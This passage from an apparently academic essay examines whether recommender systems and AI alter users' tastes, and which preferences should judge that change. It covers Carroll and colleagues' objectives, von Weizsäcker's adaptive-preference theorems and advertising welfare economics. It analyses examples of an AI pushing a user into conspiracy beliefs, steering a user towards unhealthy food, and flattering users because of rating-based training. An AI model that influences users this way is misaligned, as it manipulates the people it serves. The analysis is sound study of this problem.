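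The asymmetry also affects how to interpret the other null results. Participants in Kalra's study and the Meta studies had used a personalised feed before the researchers replaced it. Their attitudes then stayed the same, which we would expect if the feed had never influenced them, but also if it had influenced them years earlier.

### Direct measures of taste

Few researchers have set out to measure tastes themselves. Porcaro and Gómez (2022) come closest in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*. For 12 weeks, they sent daily recommendations of electronic music to 110 people in southern Europe who knew little about the genre and didn't much like it. Varied recommendations made listeners more open to and curious about the genre.

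Three months is long enough for a taste to develop, and the researchers asked listeners about the music instead of counting plays. But the listeners also lost some of their stereotypes about electronic music. A person who thought it was all nightclub music, and then heard something quiet that they liked, has corrected a belief, and their taste may not have changed. Porcaro and Gómez say only that the recommendations "may be responsible" for lasting changes in attitude.

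Ratings provide a different kind of evidence. Adomavicius and colleagues (2013), cited by Lankireddy and colleagues, found that showing people a predicted rating shifts their own rating towards it, even after they have tried the item. People tend to rate a programme higher if the site predicted they would give it four and a half stars than if it predicted one and a half. Differences in what was on offer can't explain this, since the programme is the same.

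The predicted rating on the screen may have made the programme more enjoyable, as an expensive label can do for wine. Or it may have changed only the rating people gave, because few people have a precise score in mind for a sitcom. Researchers could test this by offering viewers a choice between another episode and something else of known value. Either way, the site's prediction is partly self-fulfilling, which is the problem Khosrowi and Beck raised.

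The evidence supports much stronger conclusions about consumption than about tastes. Recommendations change what people watch, partly by putting items in front of them and partly by giving them information about those items. They can also change opinions on current issues, at least on X in 2023. Nobody has yet shown in a large experiment that recommendations change what people like when exposure and information are held equal. Modest effects on tastes are still probable, since people pick up tastes from radio stations and older siblings, and it would be odd if several hours a day of selected music and video had no effect.

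The gap exists partly because platforms have little need to fill it. Sigerson and colleagues describe the typical industry problem as using a week of clicks and likes to predict how many people will be using a service in six months. A company can solve that problem without knowing whether its users' tastes have changed or its algorithm has only become better at predicting them.

The missing experiment would not be very difficult to run. Kalra's partner was willing to show two million people random posts for a month, even though this considerably reduced viewing. A platform could take two groups that had spent six months on different algorithms, clear their lists of followed accounts, and show both groups the same random selection of posts for a day or two. If the groups still chose differently after seeing samples of everything on offer, the algorithms would have changed what they like.

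## Choosing which preferences judge the change

Suppose someone runs the missing experiment and finds that Ana's feed changed her tastes. She isn't mistaken about any facts, and she now values the feed at €14 and the book at €8. An assessor still has to choose between her old values, her new values and the values she would have had without the feed, or count only what all of them support.

Whether the change counts as an improvement depends on which preferences we use to judge it. Suppose that without the preview, Ana's friends would have persuaded her to value the feed at €9, while she still valued the book at €10. In the swap, she gave up the book and paid Ben €5 for the feed.

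| Values used | Ana's gain from the swap |
|---|---|
| Old values | 6 − 10 − 5 = −9 |
| Values without the preview | 9 − 10 − 5 = −6 |
| New values | 14 − 8 − 5 = +1 |
| Only what all three support | Not an improvement |

### When old and new tastes agree

Economists faced this problem when studying advertising. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003) distinguishes three views of why people respond to advertising: it changes their tastes, informs them, or makes the product itself more enjoyable. Only the first view requires an assessor to choose between people's tastes before and after the advertising, and some economists looked for results that would hold under either set of tastes.

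In *Advertising and Welfare* (1978), Dixit and Norman concluded that markets produce too much taste-changing advertising in a wide range of plausible conditions. They reached this result even when they judged welfare by the tastes people have after the advertising and counted the advertiser's profits as a benefit. According to Goddard's *Advertising and Consumer Welfare* (1996), they measured consumers' loss as the rise in price multiplied by the quantity bought.

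A campaign can be profitable and still do net harm, whether buyers' old or new tastes are used to judge it. Suppose a firm sells 100 pairs of shoes at €50, and each pair costs €20 to make. A €140 campaign allows it to sell 102 pairs at €51. Its revenue rises by €202 and its costs by €180, so it gains €22. Buyers lose about €100 by their new tastes, because they pay €1 more for each of the 100 pairs they would have bought anyway, and the two extra pairs are worth only about what they pay for them. They lose slightly more by their old tastes, because the two extra pairs weren't worth even €50 to them. Either loss is far larger than the firm's gain.

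The comparison ranks both outcomes by a single set of tastes, so the buyers' first 100 pairs count equally with and without the campaign, even though the buyers like those pairs more than they used to.

The result depends on the price rising and on buyers being alike. In *Advertising and Welfare*, Shapiro (1980) pointed out that it fails when there is more than one consumer, because Dixit and Norman assumed that the goods already belonged to the people who would want them most after the advertising. If advertising changes some people's tastes more than others', moving goods between them can produce a gain, as when Ana and Ben's swap gained them €2 by the new values. But the feed deserves no credit for that gain, because it created the need for the swap, just as Galbraith's doctor created the need for the hospital beds he filled.

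Steedman's *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics* describes a clearer case. A seller uses some of its own goods on promotion, which shifts buyers' tastes and gets the seller a better price. In his main example, the seller ends up consuming more of both goods in the economy. The total is fixed, so the buyers must have less of both. They are therefore worse off by their old tastes, their new tastes or any others on which more is better. Steedman notes that in other versions the buyers end up with more of one good. They may then be better off by one set of tastes and worse off by the other, so the assessor has to choose between them.

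### A model in which the user can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways of choosing which preferences to judge the change by. It starts from a standard model in which an AI takes a series of actions, a "reward function" gives each action a score, and the best plan has the highest expected total. The paper replaces the model's fixed reward function with one that depends on the user's state of mind $\theta$, which the AI's actions can alter.

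The paper's main example is Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist. At each step, the AI either shows him conspiracy theories (a "push") or leaves him alone. A push makes him a believer, and if the AI then leaves him alone, he goes back to his original state of mind.

| Who is scoring | Push | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Believing Bob | +100 | −100 |

Each version of Bob also has a view about what should happen to the other. The original Bob wants the AI never to push, even if he has become a believer, while the believer wants it always to push. Over three steps, constant pushing scores −300 by the original Bob's reward function and +300 by the believer's. Carroll and colleagues call this situation normatively ambiguous because no plan is best by every reward function the user could come to have.

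In the formulas below, $r_\theta(t)$ is the score that a user in state of mind $\theta$ gives to what happens at step $t$. The steps run from 0 to $H-1$, and the AI maximises the expected value of each sum.

### Following users as they change

The real-time objective scores each step by the user's state of mind at that step:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_{\theta_t}(t).$$

One option is to judge each moment by the preferences the person has at that time. This is appealing because the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it. Recommender systems that learn to maximise engagement over time come close to this objective, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

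For Bob, the first push scores −100 because the original Bob is judging it. Every later push scores +100 because the believer is.

| Number of steps | Always push | Never push |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | +10 |
| 2 | 0 | +20 |
| 3 | +100 | +30 |
| 10 | +800 | +100 |

Pushing pays from the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for settings with a finite number of situations, no chance events and two states of mind, where one particular action moves the user permanently from the old state to the new one. Let $\bar r_{\text{new}}$ be the long-run average score per step that some plan can get from the changed user, and $\bar r_{\text{old}}$ the best long-run average from a user the AI never changes. If

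$$\bar r_{\text{new}} - \bar r_{\text{old}} > \varepsilon$$

for some positive $\varepsilon$, then over a long enough period every plan that is best by the real-time objective changes the user.

The theorem holds because the loss from changing someone is limited, while the gain grows with every later step. It doesn't quite cover Bob, because he recovers when left alone, but the arithmetic is similar. Compared with leaving him alone throughout, the first push loses 110 points and each later push gains 90. Even if each later push gained only one point, pushing would produce a higher total from the 112th step on. Someone who used the service daily would reach that step in under four months.

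This result shows which plan scores best, but a real system may never find that plan. Carroll and colleagues say it is still unknown whether recommender systems in use discover harmful long-term strategies.

Using the real-time objective also means assuming that ratings from different states of mind are on the same scale. If the original Bob's dislike of the first push counted as −1,000, pushing would give a higher total only from the 13th step on. We can't set the scale by asking him, since each version of Bob would have a reason to exaggerate.

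The objective can even favour a change that nobody wants. In another of the paper's examples, the user's original and changed selves both prefer being left alone to being pushed. The original self scores these options at 5 and 0, and the changed self scores them at 25 and 20. Over three steps, always leaving the user alone earns 15 points, while pushing twice and then leaving the user alone earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The AI pushes only because the changed self scores both options higher.

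One possible remedy is the myopic objective, which maximises only the current step's score, $r_{\theta_t}(t)$. An AI with this objective has no reason to accept −100 now for a later reward, so it leaves the original Bob alone. But it will keep pushing a Bob who already believes, and some kinds of influence raise the score immediately. Clickbait gets clicks now but loses readers' trust later, so a myopic system keeps showing it to readers who haven't yet lost that trust. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

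It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. A recommender may simply choose the video with the longest predicted viewing session. But if engineers keep retraining it on the results, under ideal conditions it ends up choosing the same videos as a system built to plan ahead.

The final-reward objective judges everything by the state of mind the user ends up in:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_{\theta_H}(t).$$

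This is appealing because it draws on hindsight. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly argues that an AI should follow people's later answers if their moral judgments changed between rounds of questions because they had thought more about the cases.

But of the eight objectives, this one gives an AI the most freedom to influence people. Even a single push raises the AI's score, because the changed Bob rates it at +100, while leaving him alone would have scored only +10. Carroll and colleagues give a more ordinary example. Alice, who has health problems, asks her assistant to help her eat well. The assistant learns that soothing her worries will eventually satisfy her more than encouraging her to eat vegetables, and she ends up contentedly eating fast food.

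Developers often train chatbots on ratings people give after reading an answer, which resembles this objective and may help explain why chatbots flatter. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as judged by themselves. If people judge afterwards, what happened to Bob and Alice would pass that test. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the same objection to judging any AI system only by whether it satisfies the preferences people express.

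### Holding to earlier preferences

The initial-reward objective uses the user's state of mind at the start:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_{\theta_0}(t).$$

An AI that judges a change by people's earlier preferences gains nothing by making them easier to please, because their later satisfaction doesn't count. People also sometimes ask others to hold them to an earlier wish. For example, Alice might tell her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Her instruction would be pointless if the assistant gave in the first time she asked for a burger.

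The drawback is that early preferences can get locked in. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the AI learns what he wants, the AI's best plan is to keep him believing in them, and to draw him back into those beliefs if he recovers. A therapy chatbot that learned its client's wishes at the first session might encourage the habits of thought that brought the client to therapy.

The objective can even require an AI to change someone. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores every further step at −10. The AI must still keep him writing, because the objective counts only his original ambition.

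People's tastes also change without any help from AI. The natural-shifts objective allows for this by using the no-AI baseline. At each step it weights every state of mind by how likely the user would have been to have it without the system:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t=\theta \mid \text{no AI})\; r_\theta(t).$$

This approach produced the −6 for Ana. It allows for people growing up, making friends and changing their minds, but gives the AI no credit for tastes it produced. Under it, the AI leaves Bob alone. But it doesn't help the poet, because he would have kept his ambition without the AI, so the AI still sends him off to write. It also gives no weight to improvements that only the AI could bring about, such as a client's new outlook after months with a good therapy chatbot.

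The baseline is also hard to estimate, because a feed has to show something, and even a chronological feed influences people. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. Estimating the baseline is harder when many people use the same feed, because the friends who would have influenced Ana may have had their own tastes changed by it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from a single user to whole populations.

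The constrained objective is stricter. It maximises real-time scores, but only among plans under which the user's state of mind develops exactly as it would have without the AI:

$$\max \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_{\theta_t}(t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid \text{AI}) = P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid \text{no AI}).$$

This protects both Bob and the poet. It also prohibits influence that everyone involved would welcome, such as a tutor making a pupil fond of mathematics. In most of the paper's examples, the only plan it allows is to do nothing.

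### Picking one set of preferences as the right one

The privileged-reward objective judges every step by a single chosen state of mind, $\theta^*$, whether or not the user ever has it:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_{\theta^*}(t).$$

The informed-preference standard is a version of this. In the model, $\theta$ includes beliefs and moods as well as tastes, and the conspiracy theories changed what Bob believes. If the theories are false, the standard can settle his case. The poet is a harder case because he needn't be wrong about anything. He knows that poetry may make him unhappy and wants it anyway.

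In cases like the poet's, someone has to decide which preferences are the right ones. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, argues that a person's choices can't reveal their "true" preferences. Someone who plans to stop scrolling at eleven and is still scrolling at midnight may be a patient person who gave in to temptation, in which case the plan shows what they really want. But they may also be an impatient person whose anxiety about the distant future made them plan too strictly, in which case the plan was the mistake. Bernheim shows that these two explanations can fit exactly the same choices.

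He also doubts that psychology or neuroscience can show which of a person's motives to count as preferences, even if they can identify those motives. He calls following one motive over the others "an arbitrary external subjective judgment". That seems too strong when there is independent evidence of a mistake, such as a false belief. His objection is harder to answer when the dispute is only about what to value.

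Even the right choice of $\theta^*$ doesn't guarantee a good result. If an assessor privileges the poet's ambition, the AI will lead him to a life that makes him give up that ambition, and will then hold him to it anyway.

### Counting only what every version of the person accepts

Bernheim and the economist Antonio Rangel define welfare in terms of choice, which avoids the search for true preferences. Under their rule, one option is better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Ana chose the book before the preview and the feed after it, so the rule ranks neither above the other. If she would choose an ad-free feed over the same feed with ads both before and after the preview, the ad-free feed is better for her. An assessor can therefore judge some of the feed's design choices without settling whether she should have the feed.

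The last objective in Carroll and colleagues' comparison, which they call ParetoUD, applies a similar idea to AI systems. Let $V_\theta$ be the expected total score of a plan when a user in state of mind $\theta$ judges all of it. A plan is "unambiguously desirable" if

$$V_\theta(\text{plan}) \ge V_\theta(\text{doing nothing})\quad\text{for every } \theta \text{ the user could reach}.$$

Among the plans that pass, the AI picks one that it can't improve for any state of mind without making the plan worse for another. This applies the idea of a Pareto improvement to different versions of one person instead of different people. It doesn't require a common scale, because the AI doesn't have to add one version's scores to another's. According to Carroll and colleagues, each of the other seven objectives can lead to a plan that is worse than doing nothing for at least one version of the user.

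In the paper's example of success, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI can persuade Taylor to do either. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but they and the present Taylor all think that staying undecided is the worst outcome. The rule therefore allows the AI to help by recommending either career.

Bob is the more typical case. The original Bob scores each push 110 points below being left alone, so any plan with a push in it fails. The believer's enthusiasm can't make up for this, because a gain to one version of Bob never offsets a loss to another. This rule protects Bob, but it also blocks useful actions. Suppose the AI could also filter out the conspiracy theories that Bob's friends send him. The original Bob would be grateful, but the believer would object, so the rule would forbid the filter. The believer's objection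 counts even if the AI never turns Bob into a believer, because it could.

Each state of mind that the user could reach adds a possible veto, and an AI with more ways of influencing people can usually lead them to more such states. Doing nothing always passes the test, and in many settings it is the only option that does. Arrow's complaint about considering only changes that injure nobody applies here too, because the rule favors the status quo, perhaps without justification.

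The rule is also hard to apply, because the assessor needs to know how each version of the person judges every step, including past ones. Bernheim points out that choices can show what people want now and later but not how they feel about what has already happened, since nobody can choose the past. Ana would have to tell us whether she is now glad of her earlier evenings with the book.

In 2022, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed a less demanding test for nudges, which is that people should judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it happens. This gives a veto to two versions of the person rather than to every version they could have become. The test still detects the problem in Bob's case, which a test applied only afterwards would miss. It would allow the filter as long as Bob doesn't become a believer.

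### Weighing earlier and later selves

An assessor can take every version of Ana seriously without giving each one a veto. Parfit argued that people always evaluate their lives from some particular point in time, which would rule out a neutral view of Ana's whole life. He described a "present-aim" theory, under which people should act on their current aims without giving special weight to their future ones. Carroll and colleagues compare this theory to judging by the initial reward. Parfit also described a "self-interest" theory, under which people should do what is best for them in the long run even if it conflicts with what they want now.

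L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that people have no rational basis for making some choices, such as having a child, because those choices change them so much, and partly because they can't know in advance what the new life will be like. An assessor with data on thousands of earlier users may be able to predict how the feed will change Ana, so ignorance matters less here than for a prospective parent. But the prediction doesn't show whether the new Ana's opinion should count for more than the old Ana's.

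Pettigrew's answer, in a 2019 book, is to take a weighted average. If $w$ is the weight on Ana's new values, her gain from the swap is

$$w \times 1 + (1-w)\times(-9) = 10w - 9,$$

which is positive only if $w$ is above 0.9. This is useful even without agreement on the exact weight, because anyone who defends the swap must be willing to almost ignore what Ana used to want. Averaging also avoids the paralysis of the unanimous rule, since a large gain for one self can outweigh a small loss for another. But it brings back the need for a common scale.

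*A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) suggests one possible source for the weights. In its model, people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. A trait called mindset flexibility determines how much weight a person gives to their current worldview and how much to the one they expect to have later. If Ana were very flexible, she might accept the preview knowing what it would do to her, but if she were less flexible, she would refuse.

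Their theory is meant to explain behaviour, and using its weights to judge welfare would be a further step. Doing so would respect people's own attitudes to change more directly than any other rule here does. But the more easily someone could imagine being a different person, the more freely a company could turn them into one. The weights themselves can also change. Ana might agree to a month of the feed, expecting to go back to her books afterwards, but by the end of the month no longer give her old self any weight. Carroll and colleagues raise this as a problem for Pettigrew, because even reasonable weights can lead to inconsistent plans if people reset them at each decision.

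### Matching the rule to the case

Cases with the same scores can also seem to call for different choices, which makes it harder to find one formula for every case. An appendix to the paper by Carroll and colleagues describes Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's scores are the same. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the AI in Bob's case to leave him alone, but any formula that uses only the scores must treat the two cases alike.

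The example rules out leaving the choice of preferences to a formula built into the software, but the right choice may still be knowable. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on how much their model leaves out. We distinguish Bob from Diana because we know that conspiracy theories are usually false and exercise is usually healthy, and an assessor can use that knowledge too.

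An assessor can therefore first check whether the old and new preferences agree, as they do in Steedman's example, and, if they differ, whether a false belief explains the difference. If neither check settles the case, the choice of rule depends on what is at stake.

| Rule | Where it suits | Its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time: preferences at each moment | Passing moods, such as which music to play tonight | Rewards turning people into users who are easier to please |
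| Myopic: the current step only | Simple tools that people use once | Encourages clickbait and flattery, and is hard to verify |
| Final: preferences at the end | Teaching or therapy that people asked for and can look back on freely | Accepts any influence that leaves people content |
| Initial: preferences at the start | Single purchases, and instructions people give to bind themselves | Locks in old views, and may force people to live by them |
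| Natural shifts: preferences without the AI | Long use of a service, with a good comparison group | Needs a baseline that is hard to estimate, and gives no credit for growth the AI made possible |
| Constrained: no change from the natural course | Services with no good reason to change anyone, such as a payment app | Rules out welcome influence, and often leaves only inaction |
| Privileged: one chosen set of preferences | Clear mistakes, such as a false belief | Someone must defend the choice |
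| Unanimous: every version agrees | Serious changes that people did not ask for and can't easily undo | Often permits only inaction |
| Weighted average of selves | Large changes that people choose knowingly, such as a new career | Needs a common scale, and weights that nobody agrees how to set |

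## Checking that accepted improvements do not go in a circle

Every rule for choosing between Ana's old and new values has a serious drawback, so it would help to avoid the choice. The German economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker developed a way to do this between 1971 and 2024. He asks whether people accept each change, judging by the tastes they have at the time, and whether a series of accepted changes can lead them back to where they began. If it can't, he thinks we can call the series progress without deciding which tastes were right.

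*Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2013) compares changing preferences to a measuring rod whose length depends on the table it measures. Such a rod may still be useful to someone who knows how its length changes. Von Weizsäcker's first result covered only two goods, and many theorists believed it would not extend to more. Nobody followed it up until he extended it himself in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2005).

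### Accepting each step

In von Weizsäcker's model, a person's tastes depend on what they have consumed. If they consume the same basket of goods for long enough, their tastes stop changing, and von Weizsäcker calls these settled tastes the preferences induced by that basket. In the simplest version, tastes settle after one period, so this month's tastes depend only on last month's basket.

An improvement sequence is a series of baskets, each of which the person preferred to the previous one just before switching to it. Preferences are status-quo-favouring if people who move to an option they prefer still prefer it to the old one after the move. In von Weizsäcker's example, someone who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris must still prefer Paris after moving there. (He calls such preferences "adaptive", a word that Elster and Sen use for wants lowered to fit what is available.)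 Fixed preferences also meet the condition, so his theory includes the traditional one as a special case.

People who tend to prefer what they don't have are easy to exploit. Suppose a pianist sells a piano for €500, then misses it and pays €700 for a similar one. Both deals looked good at the time, but the pianist ends up with a similar piano and €200 less. Likewise, someone who always prefers the streaming service they don't have, and pays €1 for each switch, will accept every switch and keep paying forever.

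Von Weizsäcker argues that such preferences are rare, because people learn from these losses and because evolution would have selected against anyone who didn't. He also cites experiments in which people value a coffee mug more if they happen to own it. Tiring of things is a possible counterexample, since someone who ate meat yesterday may want fish today. He replies that preferences should be judged over a period long enough to include the whole cycle. For example, a listener who alternates between jazz and pop can have a stable taste for a month of both.

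### Three services and a circle

Favouring the status quo is not enough to prevent accepted improvements from going in a circle. Von Weizsäcker shows this with three baskets. Suppose the baskets are music services, a user can subscribe to only one at a time, and their tastes depend on which one they use.

| Current service | The user's ranking |
|---|---|
| A | B, then A, then C |
| B | C, then B, then A |
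| C | A, then C, then B |

A user who starts with service A moves to B, then to C, then back to A. After each move they still prefer the new service to the one they just left, so they would say in a survey that they were glad to have switched. If each switch costs €1 and they think it is worth the money, after twelve switches they have spent €12 and are back on service A.

Each of these moves passes Pettigrew's test for nudges, which requires that people judge a change beneficial both before and after it. The unanimous rule would block all of them. For example, a user of C ranks A above B, so they would veto the move from A to B. The rule prevents the circle only by keeping everyone on the first service they tried.

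An assessor can detect the circle by asking people to compare their current service with every earlier one, not just the previous one. This user would say they preferred A when they reached C.

### The two theorems

Theorem 1 gives conditions under which circles can't happen. For the version in which tastes adjust in one period, von Weizsäcker proves that no improvement sequence returns to its start if preferences are status-quo-favouring and meet three further conditions:

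- **Continuity.** A very small change in the baskets or in the person's tastes doesn't reverse a strict preference.
- **Non-satiation.** Whatever their tastes, people prefer a basket with more of every good.
- **Regularity.** With two goods, draw a curve through all the baskets that a person likes exactly as much as a given one. Under different tastes, the curve through that basket must either be identical or meet the first one only there. With more goods, there is an extra requirement. If someone would move from $x$ to $y$ and then to $z$, some mixture of $x$ and $z$ must also work as the middle step.

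The proof relies heavily on the extra requirement. Von Weizsäcker takes any improvement sequence, finds the step furthest from the plane containing the start and the end, and replaces it with a mixture of its two neighbours. Repeating this brings the whole path ever closer to the plane. Continuity is needed to ensure that the path in the limit still consists of improvements. The problem then has only two dimensions, a case he proves separately.

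This argument does not apply to the three music services, because there is no service halfway between A and C that could replace B as the middle step. The theorem is therefore better suited to choices that vary by degree, such as how many hours to spend on each of several activities, than to a choice between platforms.

A simpler proof is available if we can measure how satisfied a person is on one scale that stays the same as their tastes change. Let $U(x;q)$ be their satisfaction with basket $x$ when they have tastes $q$, and let $q_x$ be the tastes that $x$ induces. Suppose also that people are never less satisfied with a basket once they are used to it. Then for any improvement sequence $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$

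$$U(x_0;q_{x_0}) < U(x_1;q_{x_0}) \le U(x_1;q_{x_1}) < U(x_2;q_{x_1}) \le \dots$$

Satisfaction rises whenever the person moves and doesn't fall while they adjust, so they can't return to the start. Von Weizsäcker offers this only as an aid to intuition, because it depends on the kind of common scale that was a problem for the real-time objective. Theorem 1 uses only rankings. No such scale could exist for the user of the three services, because satisfaction would have to keep rising around the whole circle.

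Theorem 2 turns the absence of circles into a ranking. It keeps continuity and non-satiation, and adds that what a person ends up buying on a constant budget doesn't depend on the tastes they started with. If no improvement sequence is circular, there is then a stable ranking $V$ of all baskets, with

$$V(y)>V(x)\quad\text{exactly when an improvement sequence leads from } x \text{ to } y.$$

The ranking stays the same while the person's tastes change. It also implies that their preferences favour the status quo.

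The proof uses what people buy once their habits have settled. Suppose someone ends up with $y$ on a budget that would also have paid for $x$. Von Weizsäcker shows that an improvement sequence must then lead from $x$ to $y$. If settled purchases went in a circle, improvements would too, which the theorem has ruled out. Settled purchases are therefore consistent, and consistent purchases of this kind reveal a ranking, by an established result in economics.

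*Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (von Weizsäcker, 2014) summarises the theory as showing that improvement sequences avoid circles if and only if preferences are adaptive. But the result needs further conditions, as his three-basket example proves and the chapter *Improvement sequences* in his 2024 book *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences* notes. If tastes adjust gradually instead of in one period, he needs another assumption, roughly that a person's satisfaction with a constant basket never falls while they are getting used to it.

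### An example with jazz and pop

Von Weizsäcker illustrates the theory with two goods, where buying more of one strengthens the taste for it. Suppose a listener buys $x_1$ jazz tracks and $x_2$ pop tracks a month. Let $w$ be last month's ratio of jazz to pop. With convenient values for the example's parameters, the listener prefers whichever basket makes this number smaller:

$$\frac{w}{x_1}+\frac{1}{x_2}.$$

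A listener who is used to buying equal numbers of jazz and pop tracks keeps doing so if both cost the same. If the price of jazz then falls to a quarter of the price of pop, they buy twice as many jazz tracks as pop tracks in the first month. Buying more jazz strengthens their taste for it, so the ratio of jazz to pop rises to about 2.8 in the second month and 3.4 in the third, and eventually settles at 4.

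Suppose the listener starts with 10 tracks of each kind and is offered 40 jazz and 5 pop. They refuse, because the number would rise from 0.2 to 0.225. But they would accept 20 jazz and 7 pop, which lowers it to about 0.193. After a month of that mix, $w$ is 20/7, and they would accept the 40 jazz and 5 pop they refused before but would not go back to 10 of each.

A little algebra shows why this listener can't go in a circle. At a basket with $x_1$ jazz and $x_2$ pop tracks, the listener is used to $w=x_1/x_2$, so the number is $2/x_2$. They accept a new basket $(y_1,y_2)$ only if it gives a smaller number. The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so

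$$2\sqrt{\frac{w}{y_1y_2}}\;\le\;\frac{w}{y_1}+\frac{1}{y_2}\;<\;\frac{2}{x_2},$$

which simplifies to $y_1y_2>x_1x_2$. Every accepted move therefore raises the number of jazz tracks multiplied by the number of pop tracks. In the example, the product goes from 100 to 140 to 200. This product is the ranking $V$ of Theorem 2, and an assessor could in principle estimate it from what listeners buy after their habits have settled.

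### When software changes tastes directly

Von Weizsäcker's model is about consumption, so applying it to AI goes beyond what he claims. The theorems assume that a person's tastes change only in response to what they consume. If a chatbot or a feed can change tastes in some other way, the same basket no longer leads to the same tastes, and neither theorem applies.

Suppose a system can set the listener's $w$ itself, and its owner sells tracks and takes old ones in exchange. The listener starts with 10 tracks of each kind.

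| Trade | $w$ set by the system | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 jazz and 10 pop for 20 jazz and 4 pop | 4 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 20 jazz and 4 pop for 8 jazz and 8 pop | ¼ | 0.26 | 0.16 |

The listener gladly accepts both trades and ends up with less jazz and less pop, which is worse by any tastes that favor having more of each. If the system then stops interfering and the listener gets used to equal amounts again, they will still be glad of the last trade. The owner has gained two tracks of each kind and can start again.

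No real system is known to have this much control. Large experiments haven't yet shown that recommendations change tastes at all once exposure and information are equal. But the example shows that, before relying on von Weizsäcker's result, a company would need evidence that its users' tastes depend on what they consume and that the software has no separate influence on those tastes.

A feed that changes tastes only through what people watch could still fall within the theory, provided that users accept each step. Ana's story does not meet this condition. During the free preview she had both the book and the feed. When the preview ended she lost the feed, which left her worse off by her new tastes. Her swap with Ben made up for only part of that loss, and she had to give up the book. The whole episode is therefore not an improvement sequence, even if the preview and the swap each looked like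 an improvement at the time. The same problem arises whenever a free trial creates a habit and the company then charges for the product.

### Why the end of the path should count as better

Theorem 2 shows which baskets a person can reach by accepted steps. To conclude that those baskets are better, von Weizsäcker adds the Improvement Axiom. He assumes that people who can choose between an improvement sequence and staying where they are prefer the sequence, as long as they expect that no such sequence will lead back to its start. This is the only place where he compares one set of tastes with another, and he considers the assumption weak. He thinks people want a better life even though they know it will change what they want.

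Christoph Vanberg, an economist at Heidelberg, challenges the axiom in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, a comment published alongside the 2014 article. He finds the axiom plausible when someone learns to enjoy the piano, but much less plausible when the acquired taste is for alcohol or tobacco. A non-smoker might accept a first cigarette, want five a day a month later, and then want ten. Each step is an improvement by the person's tastes at the time, but many non-smokers who saw the whole sequence in advance would refuse to start.

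Vanberg also points out that the axiom concerns preferences between whole sequences of baskets, while the rest of the theory concerns preferences between individual baskets. Preferring a sequence doesn't imply that its last basket is better than its first. An economist needs a further assumption to conclude that, and von Weizsäcker doesn't state one.

Vanberg's most serious worry is coercion. The jazz listener with 10 tracks of each kind refuses to swap them for 40 of one and 5 of the other, but the ranking $V$ places the 40 and 5 higher. An official who trusted the ranking could conclude that the listener is mistaken and impose the swap, as a parent forces a child to practise the piano. Von Weizsäcker wouldn't want this, since he holds that a free person's choice is legitimate simply because it is theirs. But Vanberg argues that if this is the reason to respect choices, there is no need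 for a single correct ranking, and it doesn't matter whether preferences favour the status quo.

This is a strong argument against using $V$ to overrule someone, but a less convincing one that $V$ has no use. A company that must choose one default setting for millions of people can't let each of them choose it, and a regulator comparing two designs has to rank them. Here, a ranking based on steps that people would accept is better than one based on clicks. Such a ranking still needs support from outside the theory in cases like smoking, and the 2024 book keeps the Improvement Axiom.

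### Getting stuck at a worse option

Theorem 2 requires that a person's settled purchases don't depend on their starting tastes. Strong habits can break this condition. Two people with the same income, facing the same prices, may settle on different baskets because they began with different tastes, and each may prefer their own. Von Weizsäcker shows, at least for two goods, that a ranking may still exist. If it does, one of the two people is stuck with the worse basket. A series of improvements would lead to the better one, but the early steps may cost more than the person can afford, and small experiments along the way make things worse.

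He suspects that health care is like this. The British, Germans and Swiss each strongly prefer their own way of paying for it, and he guesses that the three systems are not equally good. If so, at least two of the countries could improve, but their voters would reject the change. Asking people whether they are satisfied won't reveal which country has the best system.

This leads him to the view that an advertisement may be illegitimate if it keeps people at a worse option when they would otherwise have settled at a better one. Cigarette advertising fails this test if it made someone a smoker, because quitting may take more willpower than the smoker has. He sees no reason to treat people's tastes before an advertisement as their true ones, since new products also change tastes and nobody objects.

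The same test could apply to a feed. Suppose people who join at 15 settle into four hours of scrolling a day, while similar people who join at 20 settle into one hour and spend the rest of the time with friends. Both groups may say they are content. If an assessor showed that heavy users would accept a series of steps towards the lighter pattern, but light users would accept no series of steps towards the heavier one, the feed would have kept the heavy users at a worse option. This test requires more than the old-or-new comparison because someone has to observe people along the way. A company could offer heavy users help to cut down, such as cheap tickets for evenings out, and see whether they keep the new habits when the help ends.

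### Other people's influence and later approval

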